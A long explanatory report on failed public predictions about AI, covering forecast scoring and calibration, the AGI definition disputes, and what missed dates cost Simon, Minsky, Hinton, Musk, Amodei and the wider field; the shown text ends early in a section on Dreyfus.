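# Failed public predictions about AI and what they cost the people who made them

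## How a public prediction affects the credibility of whoever makes it

A public prediction about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about what AI systems will do or cause by some date, which anyone can later check. Researchers, company heads, investors and critics have made such predictions since the field began. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice to the field's founding meeting, the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s, and counts twelve major surveys of opinion from 2006 onward.

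Many public predictions about AI have failed. Some people predicted machines or dangers that did not arrive on time, and others ruled out advances that later happened. People often assume that such failures make audiences less willing to listen to the speaker, or to the whole field, later on. If so, the harm would be greatest when a later warning was true. This assumption is hard to test, partly because it is often unclear whether a prediction failed.

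### The parts of a prediction

A complete prediction includes an event, a date, a probability and any conditions under which the claim holds. Public predictions often lack some of these. Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, complained in *Edge Master Class 2015* that prominent commentators leave out the conditions, time frame and likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. In his tournaments, people put probabilities on well-defined questions and neutral umpires keep score.

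Suppose someone predicts that "AI could soon replace most translators if progress continues," and five years later most translators still have work but spend the day correcting machine drafts for lower pay. The speaker can say that AI has replaced them, and a critic can cite employment figures to say it hasn't. "Soon" sets no deadline after which the prediction would be wrong. "Could" is worse, because according to Tetlock, people who see "could" or "might" on their own take them to mean anything from about 10% to about 85%. The speaker can therefore take credit if the event happens and has said nothing false if it doesn't. The condition "if progress continues" also lets the speaker say that progress slowed down, and cite the translators who still have work as proof.

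A checkable version might be: "By the end of 2031, official US statistics will show fewer than half as many working translators as in 2026. I put this at 60%, provided no law requires human translators in courts and hospitals." This version leaves out translators who keep their jobs at half the pay, and the speaker may have had exactly them in mind.

Precise wording also doesn't settle every dispute. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that needed an arbiter near the end of 2021 because the two sides had never agreed on what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant. The forecasting platform Metaculus tells its question writers to avoid questions like "When will the United States collapse?" and to ask instead about something like a country's score in a named index. Even so, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI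 Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. Offhand remarks in interviews will be impossible to resolve much more often than questions written by professionals.

### Credibility and its audiences

Credibility is how far an audience believes a speaker. It combines trust in the speaker's honesty with belief in the speaker's expertise. Jenkins, Harris and Lark measured it in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* by asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, how knowledgeable an expert seemed and how much they trusted the expert to give "complete and unbiased information", then averaging the two ratings. *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) divides it more finely, into expertise, integrity and benevolence (good will toward others).

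An honest mistake about a date should count only against a forecaster's expertise, but it may also damage their reputation for integrity, since Hendriks and colleagues found that ratings of the two tend to move together (a correlation of 0.51). Some critics also question motives. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do almost all the mental work people do, serves the financial interests of the people selling it. A reader who accepts this will see a company head's missed prediction as a sales pitch, and demonstrating technical skill won't restore that reader's trust.

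A failed prediction can also reduce the credibility of people or groups who didn't make it, an effect called spillover. An employee's failed prediction can count against the employer, and a famous company's can count against AI research in general. Surveys can measure the reputation of a whole field. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that US adults in 2025 rated AI scientists slightly lower than scientists in general for competence (3.65 versus 3.91 out of 5) and much lower for trustworthiness (2.97 versus 3.56).

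The effect on credibility also depends on the audience. Other researchers may have read the hedges in the original paper, while the public may have seen only a headline. Funders and officials have to act on what they hear, so a predicted date that slips by five years can lead them to waste money or pass a law too early. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats a scientist's standing with the public and with fellow scientists as separate, so a speaker can risk one without risking the other. A bold AI prediction could easily raise a researcher's standing with one group and lower it with the other.

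### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an AI system will pass some examination this year, and none does, the forecast has not failed, because it implied a 70% chance of that result. A pass would not have refuted it either, since events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. Jenkins and colleagues make the same point about "unlikely" events. If the word means 20%, one in five of them will occur. Audiences often find the speaker less credible anyway, as experiments on hazard forecasts show, but a fair definition of a failed prediction has to allow for the probability the speaker gave.

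The usual tool for this is the Brier score, after the meteorologist who proposed it in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its modern form it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If one forecaster says 90% and another says 30%, and the event does not happen, they score 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.3² = 0.09. Had it happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for "happens" and "does not happen", so its scores are twice as large.)

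The squaring is there for a reason. If a forecaster privately believes the probability is q but announces p, the score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and announces q controls only the (p − q)² term of the expected Brier score, which is zero when the two match. Lower scores are better, and a person who believes 30% expects 0.21 if they say 30% and 0.57 if they say 90%. If the score used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, that person would do best to announce 0%. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, warns against the absolute difference because it favours such extremes. These incentives don't constrain a speaker who wants a headline or an investor and isn't tracking their score.

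A single result still settles little. It does carry some information: if the true chance was 30%, a non-event was seven times as likely as it would have been at 90%. But nobody observes the true chance, and a forecaster who said 90% may simply have been unlucky. Only a series of forecasts reveals calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Kolassa gives a worked example with 64 forecasts:

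| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

This forecaster does well with mid-range probabilities but badly with the lowest ones, where two "impossible" events occurred. An audience would probably remember those two and forget the rest. Forecasting skill also requires more than good calibration. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten can say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without knowing which days are more likely to be rainy.

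It takes a long series of predictions to judge a forecaster's skill. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, compared a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, with others who made random errors. A forecaster who was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points still beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question contests. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to identify consistently good forecasters. Hardly anyone who speaks in public about AI has 100 scoreable predictions on record. The predictions they do have also tend to be right or wrong together, because claims about coding, mathematics and office work all depend on the general pace of AI progress, whereas the simulation assumed independent questions. The calibration of election forecasts is similarly hard to check, and *Information,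 incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, by Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, points out that incentives can then affect how much uncertainty a forecaster admits to.

### Four ways a prediction can turn out

Some predictions about AI get the date right. In the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. It passed the level of the human champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year a machine beat him. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this an exception among AI forecasts and suggest it helped that chess had an accepted numerical rating, while machine intelligence in general, which most forecasters were trying to predict, had none.

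Other predictions are wrong only about timing. In 2024 a commentator using the name teortaxesTex predicted that a model about as good as OpenAI's o3 would fit on fairly modest hardware by the third quarter of 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review of such claims, Taylor marked this one false but close because a comparable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came out one quarter later.

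A prediction can also be wrong in kind, meaning that events take a direction the speaker did not foresee. The invented translation forecast would be wrong in kind if cheap machine drafts created so much new demand that the number of translators grew. On the day the deadline passes, though, a prediction that is wrong in kind looks the same as one that is late, so the speaker can go on claiming for decades that it is only late. This defence works for overpredictions (claims that AI would do something sooner than it did) but not for underpredictions (claims that it would do something later than it did, or never). Taylor guessed in 2023 that AI would still fail at some word puzzle easy for humans in 2025, and later graded that guess false, which no further waiting could change.

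The last group of predictions never resolves, because the key term was vague or its meaning has since changed. "AGI" is the standard example, and *Best practices for question writing* cites it as an ambiguous term. OpenAI's charter describes it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hanna and Bender note that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no one-sentence definition. The expert panel LEAP defines it as beating the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost, and gives a 50% chance of reaching it by 2050. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term. That report grades its own predictions every year, so someone will have to decide what counts as AGI.

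In September 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test. Both those who promised AGI by the end of 2026 and those who scoffed at the idea can now find support, the first group in Huang's statement and the second in LEAP. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that the meaning of the term has slipped. Microsoft and OpenAI, which had money at stake, seem to have reached a similar view. According to 虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, their 2025 contract said OpenAI's revenue payments would end once an expert panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 they replaced that condition with a fixed date, 2030.

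### What would count as evidence of a cost

The most direct sign that a plainly failed prediction hurt the credibility of whoever made it would be a fall in their credibility ratings. Researchers can compare ratings from before and after the failure in a laboratory, but hardly anyone collects the earlier ratings outside one. Walter and colleagues asked about AI scientists in 2024 and 2025 and found no significant change overall, but their questions covered competence, values and unintended consequences, not forecasts.

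The effect of a source's credibility can fade within weeks. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles under the names of trusted or distrusted sources. Immediately afterwards, a net 23% of cases moved toward the article's view when the source was trusted, against 6.6% when it was not. Four weeks later the gap had gone, with roughly 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. One article dealt with a dated prediction, that television would reduce the number of cinemas by 1955. The trusted source had no advantage on that article even at the start, though with only about 30 students on each side this may be chance. A damaged reputation might therefore do less harm than the ratings suggest, at least where audiences forget who said what, though it may do more when opponents keep reminding them.

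Funding is even harder to interpret as a sign of credibility. Budgets depend on the economy, elections and what rival fields offer, so a cut that follows a failed promise may have other causes. Even people's stated support for funding is only loosely related to reputation. In the 2025 survey by Walter and colleagues, people's views of AI scientists, together with their politics, explained about 20% of the variation in support for federal funding of AI research, compared with about 46% for science in general.

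Losing access to officials would be a penalty, but access doesn't closely follow forecasting accuracy. Tetlock compared the columnist Thomas Friedman, a frequent White House guest whose forecasting record nobody has measured, with Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska who had no such access despite an excellent record over hundreds of scored questions. If officials keep inviting an AI forecaster after a failed prediction, they may have forgiven the failure, or they may never have checked whether the prediction came true.

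The easiest evidence to find that a failed prediction damaged someone's credibility is an opponent quoting it, but this is also the weakest evidence. It shows that someone, usually a person who already disagreed, thought the quotation would be useful. It says little about whether any listener changed their mind. Critics also choose what to quote, so the predictions that came true drop out of the record. To measure the damage to credibility from one prediction, a researcher would need a similar speaker who did not make it and who faced the same audience over the same years, and such a speaker is rarely available.

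## Predictions that AI would arrive sooner than it did

Historians can compare each famous overprediction about AI with what had happened by its deadline, then look for anything the speaker, the speaker's employer or the field lost because of it. But none of these speakers can be matched with a similar person who made no prediction, so there is no direct comparison to show what would have happened otherwise.

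### Simon, Newell and Minsky

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, told a meeting of operations researchers that machines could already think, learn and create. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell published the talk the next year. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics took seriously. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

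By 1967 no computer was close to the chess title or had proved a theorem that mathematicians thought important. Both took about thirty years longer. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and in 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. If the four-colour theorem of 1976 counts, where a computer checked the cases for a human proof, the theorem prediction was only nine years late. The claims about music and psychology are too vague to grade.

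Simon also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this to 1965, when it appeared in one of Simon's books, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960. Simon immediately added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. Even if machines can do everything, it is more efficient to use them where their lead is largest and leave the rest to people. Simon expected people to keep rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of open-ended problem solving. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting a machine with human-level general intelligence. The claim still failed, since the machines of 1980 (or 1985) could not do most human work. But Simon did not predict the end of human employment,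 although the quoted sentence can give that impression when read alone.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, supposedly made a much more extreme prediction. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky had promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". According to Darrach, Minsky added that the machine would educate itself to genius level a few months later. No such machine existed in 1978, when the eight years ended.

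Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article came out, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation made up, according to the histories that Muehlhauser collected. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot that the article was about, complained that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". All this makes Darrach an unreliable witness, but it doesn't prove that he invented the quotation. Minsky's later claim that he was cautious in 1970 isn't strong evidence either. He recalled agreeing with a colleague, John McCarthy, that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so dates from 1981.

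Minsky's forecasting record doesn't depend only on the disputed quotation in *Life*. In 1967 he wrote, in a book nobody disputes, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That prediction also failed, but the one in *Life* is more quotable and seems to have hurt his reputation, even though he may never have said it.

It is hard to find any way these failures hurt the three men. Minsky won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 1969. Simon and Newell won it in 1975, eight years after their deadline, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Juries gave those prizes for research, not forecasting, so they show only that colleagues did not hold the forecasts against the men. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did hold the forecasts against them, in a 1965 report attacking the field's optimism. Muehlhauser,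 who thinks the attack was largely correct, found that AI researchers hardly answered it.

### Did the predictions cause the first AI winter?

Failed predictions are usually said to have hurt the field rather than the people who made them. In this account, researchers promised too much, and funders noticed and withdrew their money, causing an "AI winter" in the 1970s. People usually cite two official reports as evidence, one American and one British.

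In 1954 researchers at Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating about sixty Russian sentences. Léon Dostert, one of the leaders, suggested that machine translation might be achieved in important areas within three to five years. Twelve years later, in a report on machine translation, the US government advisory committee ALPAC found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in prospect. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

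Dostert's promise and the funding cut both concerned machine translation, so a causal link is plausible. But ALPAC also compared costs, and found that human translators were cheaper, better and not in short supply. A project that had promised nothing would have failed that comparison too. Dostert's optimism probably helped to raise the money, so it may have made the eventual cut larger without causing it. The committee had no reason to consider Simon and Newell's statements about chess.

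Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to survey AI, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He also described letters from respected scientists who said that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might overtake people by 2000. The forecasts clearly irritated him. The British government afterwards ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

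Lighthill also complained that methods that worked on toy problems broke down on larger ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council had commissioned the survey partly because AI researchers at Edinburgh were quarrelling with one another. So the broken promises were one of Lighthill's reasons, and no one can say whether the cut would have happened without them.

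DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was the main funder of AI in the United States. The roboticist Hans Moravec told the historian Daniel Crevier that researchers had promised DARPA far too much, felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, and so promised more, until some officials decided to teach them a lesson. This is direct testimony that overprediction cost people money, but it relies on one participant's memory and concerns grant proposals rather than public remarks. Congress had meanwhile passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required DARPA to favour research with a military use. This would have hurt basic AI research even if its leaders had promised less.

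Patrick Winston, who led the MIT laboratory after Minsky, said in 1982 that "when it was difficult to get funding for AI", researchers had found themselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration. If he was right, scarce funding was at least as much a cause of bold predictions as a result of them.

Historians also disagree about how severe the AI winter was. Muehlhauser compares the textbook account with that of Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who later wrote a history of the field. Nilsson calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. A student who visited the MIT laboratory in 1974, a year after Lighthill's report, remembered explosive growth. Research on neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, did lose nearly all its funding, but the textbook attributes this to a 1969 book rather than to missed deadlines.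 In that book, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks could not do certain things.

If the bold forecasts did cause some of the cuts, many of the people who lost money had not made any. Muehlhauser classified 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that only five were by the earliest AI scientists and dated from before 1971. Most early papers in the field did not mention timing at all. Muehlhauser goes no further than calling it possible that most researchers were more sceptical than Simon and Minsky and simply had less reason to write about it. A survey from 1972, the year before Lighthill's report appeared, gives some support to this idea. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence:

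| Expected wait | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

Nearly three quarters of the survey's respondents expected to wait more than twenty years for AI. Some may have been more optimistic earlier and changed their minds, so the survey can't show what the field believed in 1960. But it does suggest that cutting funding for the whole field in 1973 because of its wild promises was a clear case of spillover, since it punished a majority who did not share that optimism.

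The longest-lasting effect may have been to make researchers more cautious about what they said. The collection Muehlhauser used contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn younger colleagues against repeating the mistake. By then the money had come back. Britain restored its funding in the early 1980s, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, mostly by selling expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. That market collapsed soon afterwards, in what people call the second AI winter. Muehlhauser thinks the hype of the 1980s was mainly about these narrow products, so the collapse is poor evidence about what happens to people who predict human-level machines.

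### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, made his best-known failed prediction at a 2016 conference in Toronto. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years (*Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, The Star, 2025, reprinted from the *New York Times*). *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that Hinton allowed ten years at most, and compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down.

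Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, remembers that the other AI researchers on stage did not object and that the argument seemed compelling. Gans separates the prediction that machines would take over the reading of images from the advice to stop training people. Hinton was an expert on the technology, but the advice also depended on hospitals, insurers, regulators and patients, which he knew much less about. A radiologist's specialist training takes five or six years in the United States, so a country that followed the advice would have started to run short of new radiologists almost exactly when the machines were due, leaving no margin for error.

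The predicted technology did partly arrive. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and later models that did the same for hundreds of diseases in benchmark tests. By 2025, US regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most were built for a single task on one type of image, and a model's accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points outside the hospital that supplied its training data.

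Radiologists, meanwhile, did well. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the US grew by about 10% in ten years. Mousa reports that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that average income was $520,000, more than 48% above 2015. (Quiroz-Gutierrez gives $571,000 for the same year, from a different survey.) US consumer prices rose by roughly 36% over the same period, so by Mousa's figures, real pay rose by about a tenth.

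Radiologists stayed in work for several reasons. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Their total time included teaching, hands-on procedures and meals, so the share is probably higher for a radiologist who mostly reads scans. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay only when a licensed physician does the final reading, and malpractice insurers have been unwilling to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Radiology caseloads also grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made scans quicker and cheaper. John Mongan, a radiologist quoted in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, thinks the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

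Hinton has admitted the error twice, and conceded more the second time. In May 2025, he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. WCBM's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes a fuller explanation from June 2026. Hinton still called the prediction "way early", but he also admitted errors that went beyond timing. He accepted that cheaper readings had led hospitals to order more scans instead of employing fewer radiologists, and said he hadn't known enough about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and did nothing except interpret scans.

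The second admission gave Hinton's opponents something new to use against him. A clip of the interview spread online in early September 2026, while Hinton was warning that AI might cause a catastrophe. Bolt (2026), in the column for the conservative site Townhall that WCBM republished, asked how anyone could trust politicians and activists calling for "sweeping bans" if Hinton could be so wrong about a field next to his own. Later that month Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, went on the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein's show. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang dismissed Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of societal collapse as unscientific, and said of people who predict disaster from AI, "Their track record is horrible."

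Huang used the radiologists as evidence against Hinton. According to *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, Huang claimed Hinton had predicted that AI would completely replace radiologists within five years and had wanted medical schools to stop admitting students at once. Hinton never called for medical schools to stop admitting students, but the exaggeration may come from the Chinese translation of Huang's words.

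The radiology forecast is fair evidence that Hinton is a poor judge of labour markets. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe, which depends on how capable AI systems become and whether people can control them, not on how hospitals respond to cheaper scans. Hinton had also told CNN in August that his figure was a "wild guess", a far more modest claim than "completely obvious". Huang has a financial interest in the matter, since Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on.

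Other writers have used Hinton's mistake to criticize people in AI who don't share his opinions. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites it as a warning about claims by Sam Altman of OpenAI and others that AI will soon replace whole professions. The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, opens with the 2016 remark, then describes a shortage in the San Francisco area of radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners and were not the subject of Hinton's forecast.

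Hinton still addressed senators on 16 September, six days after Bolt's column. Senator Bernie Sanders was to hold the bipartisan briefing on AI's dangers, as Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 9 September. The other planned speakers were the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and none of the big AI companies was sending anyone, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. As he left, Hinton told reporters that there was perhaps a year left to set limits on AI, as Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reports from the Greek edition of HuffPost. This is another prediction with a date, and it can be checked in September 2027. Tegmark said afterwards that lawmakers were taking AI risks more seriously, in an interview with Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*.

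Sanders already agreed with Hinton about the danger, so the invitation is little evidence of how senators who disagreed saw Hinton. Some of them may have discounted what they heard because of his forecast about radiologists, but nobody asked them. By 2026 Hinton also had a Nobel prize, awarded in 2024, which probably helped his standing more than the forecast hurt it.

Students who might have taken Hinton's advice had the most to lose from it. Tonie Reincke, a Texas radiologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, worries that talk of AI replacing radiologists discourages medical students and could worsen the shortage. The record number of training places doesn't show whether she is right, because it measures how many trainees hospitals wanted, not how many students applied.

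### Musk's dates

Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has repeatedly given short deadlines and missed them.

| When Musk said it | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Cars with complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | Drivers still had to supervise |
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla never made the trip by then |
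| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road | 2020 | None in service |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human, "probably" | End of 2025 | Not achieved |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee supervising in each car. The kind of self-driving service that had been forecast did therefore arrive late, but the million robotaxis predicted for 2020 were still five years overdue.

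*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) gives the full wording of the two claims about AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply. He argues that Musk made the same prediction both times and quietly moved the date from 2025 to 2027. That is a little unfair, because in 2024 Musk compared AI with a single person and said "my guess" and "probably", while his 2026 claim is bolder, covering every task that doesn't involve moving physical objects, with no hedge. The 2026 claim still counts against the first, because a machine smarter than any human in 2025 should not need two more years to master digital work. Musk also predicted in 2024 that the combined computing power of AI would exceed that of all humans within five years, a claim that stays open until 2029.

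Musk is the only speaker here whose forecasts have led to court cases. In those cases, claims about how Tesla described its cars have got further than claims about its predicted dates. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders who said the company had misled them about self-driving. US securities law gives companies considerable protection for statements about future plans. In August 2025 another federal judge allowed California drivers who had bought Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" package to sue as a group over Tesla's claims that the cars already had the hardware they needed to drive themselves. The judge did not decide whether Tesla was liable.

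Two other cases concerned what Tesla's existing software could do. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot software, after the victims' lawyers argued that the company and Musk had oversold it. That December California's motor vehicle department found that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers and threatened to suspend Tesla's sales licence for 30 days. Tesla avoided the suspension in early 2026 by changing its marketing. Neither action was a penalty for a failed prediction, but years of confident predictions may have helped persuade drivers that the software was better than it was.

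Investors do not seem to have minded Musk's missed dates. In November 2025 more than three quarters of voting Tesla shareholders approved a pay package that could be worth about a trillion dollars to him. One of its targets is a million robotaxis in commercial operation, the number Musk had promised for 2020. Marcus blames journalists, who in his view report Musk's forecasts without mentioning the earlier ones. He asks why Musk should stop when the forecasts raise Tesla's share price, though he does not measure that effect. Shareholders knew about the missed dates when they voted, and perhaps cared more about what Tesla was working toward than about when it would get there.

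### Amodei and the 90%

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what the software should do. He attached no probability to either prediction, whereas *AI 2027*, a scenario published a few weeks later, gave ranges for its dates.

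The later of Amodei's two deadlines for AI to write 90% of code fell on 10 September 2025. Whether the forecast came true depends on whose code he meant, and he didn't say. If he meant all new code worldwide, it failed. In April 2025 the heads of Google and Microsoft estimated that AI wrote around 30% of their companies' new code, or a little less at Microsoft, and both companies had strong reasons to use AI heavily. No published estimate shows that share tripling across the software industry in the following five months.

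If Amodei meant Anthropic's code, he may have been right or only slightly late. In October 2025 he said that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports a figure from Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing. A company can face legal trouble for false statements in such a filing, so the figure is more reliable than a remark on stage. It shows that Anthropic had passed 90% by September 2026, twelve months after the deadline, but not when it first did so.

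The share is also an odd measure of how much work AI has taken over. In the same filing Anthropic put the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Suppose an engineer wrote one unit of code a day in 2024, all of it by hand, and still writes one unit by hand today. With a total of 45 units, the AI share is

44 / 45 ≈ 98%

even though the engineer is typing as much as before. Anthropic's engineers do in fact write less by hand and spend more of their time directing and reviewing. But the example shows that a company could pass 90% without AI replacing any of the code its people used to write, simply because AI adds so much more. Someone who heard Amodei's forecast in 2025 as a warning about programmers' jobs was hearing something that the 90% can't confirm or refute.

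Critics mocked Amodei when September 2025 passed, but there is little sign that he suffered otherwise. Marcus complains that mainstream journalists often give Amodei "a free ride". The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, found company leaders' forecasts only slightly too optimistic overall. Amodei has since forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which will be harder to defend by choosing whose figures to use. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has more recently argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a good reason to include that possibility in the forecast from the start.

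### Who paid

The people who made these predictions suffered least from them. Simon, Newell, Minsky and Hinton went on to win the highest prizes available to them, and Musk's shareholders offered him a fortune. Each had a body of research or a company that audiences could weigh against a wrong date. Hinton comes closest to having been harmed personally, since his opponents now bring up his prediction about radiologists when he warns about something else. But nobody has shown that this led anyone to reject a warning they would otherwise have believed.

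Tesla is the clearest example of an employer paying for a failed prediction. It paid because it was selling a product that customers could compare with the description. The 1957 chess forecast gave nobody grounds to demand a refund because it didn't describe a product for sale. Anthropic does sell coding software, but its customers can see for themselves how much code Claude writes for them, so they have little reason to care whether Amodei's date was right.

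The strongest case that failed predictions hurt the whole field comes from the 1970s, when a few government bodies paid for most AI research. A disappointed official could cut the budgets of researchers who had never predicted anything. That arrangement no longer exists, and in 2026 much of the money comes from investors and customers, who have kept paying despite many missed deadlines. They could still all lose patience at once, as the buyers of expert systems did in the 1980s.

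People remember all of these cases because the speakers stayed famous, so the sample is biased. A young researcher who lost a job in 1968 after promising a sceptical department head too much would not appear in any collection of AI predictions. Failed predictions therefore probably do more harm to the people who make them than these careers suggest, and the harm may fall mostly on people with no prizes or shareholders to protect them.

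## Predictions that AI would fail or arrive much later than it did

Some critics of the early promises about AI also made claims that failed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field's optimism in 1965, was the first to become famous for doing so.

### Dreyfus and the chess program

Dreyfus wrote the attack, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He noted that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program in 1960, and that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", although a machine was supposed to be world champion within two years. In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. A newsletter for AI researchers wrote in a headline that a ten-year-old could beat the machine, but the machine could beat Dreyfus.

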